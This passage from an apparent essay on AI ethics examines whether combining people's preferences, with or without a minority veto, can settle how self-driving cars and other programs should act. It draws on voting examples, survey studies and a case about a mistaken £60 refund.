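The three can block the last policy because they prefer three quarters of the options to it, and 3/7, or 0.43, is more than the remaining 0.25. They can't block "at least two", because they prefer only half of the options to it, and 0.43 is less than 0.5. A single objector couldn't block any of the policies that the other nine accepted. The veto therefore limits how far the majority can go but doesn't guarantee that the car will follow the minority's rule. The veto also depends on which options are listed. If the only choices were "never" and "any", the three would lose it.

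Dong and colleagues tested several rules on existing data, including 319 cases in which people ranked four AI responses to an ethical prompt and could mark any as unacceptable. In 50 of those cases, a rule that accepts every response most people approve of let through at least one that a united minority was large enough to veto. The rule had the same problem in 37 of 60 tests based on choices about kidney patients. The kidney result is less direct because the researchers inferred which patients each person would accept from that person's value weights. They also assumed that people answer honestly, and left open whether people could gain by exaggerating their objections.

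### Whether counting preferences can settle what is right

Even a fair method of combining preferences shows only what people want. In forced choices, Moral Machine visitors tended to save executives over homeless people. More answers would make the estimate of that preference more precise, but wouldn't make it right for a car to act on that preference. A veto doesn't solve this problem either, because the minority using it may be defending a prejudice.

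Noothigattu and colleagues reply that philosophers have argued about ethical principles for centuries, and a self-driving car has to act even though the arguments aren't settled. They suggest adding principles to the system as people agree on them and using the combined preferences for the remaining cases. They also cite the argument that combining many people's views can cancel out individual moral mistakes. Averaging works for mistakes that go in different directions, but it preserves a prejudice that most people share.

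A more modest reason to collect preferences is that they can inform a policy without showing that it is right. The surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest that requiring cars to sacrifice their passengers might lead people to keep driving more dangerous cars. That matters on almost any moral view, although the surveys don't establish whether cars should sacrifice their passengers. Preferences can also help governments choose among policies that the law and basic rights allow. A government could forbid cars to consider age, as the German commission recommended, and still ask the public how to divide the remaining risk between passengers and cyclists. People will disagree about where to set such limits, and counting votes won't show who has the better argument.

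A program with one user needs limits too. The extra £60 belongs to the retailer, so Ben isn't entitled to give it to charity, even after thinking about it for an hour. His program can reasonably follow his preferences about his own money, but it also has to consider the retailer's claim to the £60.
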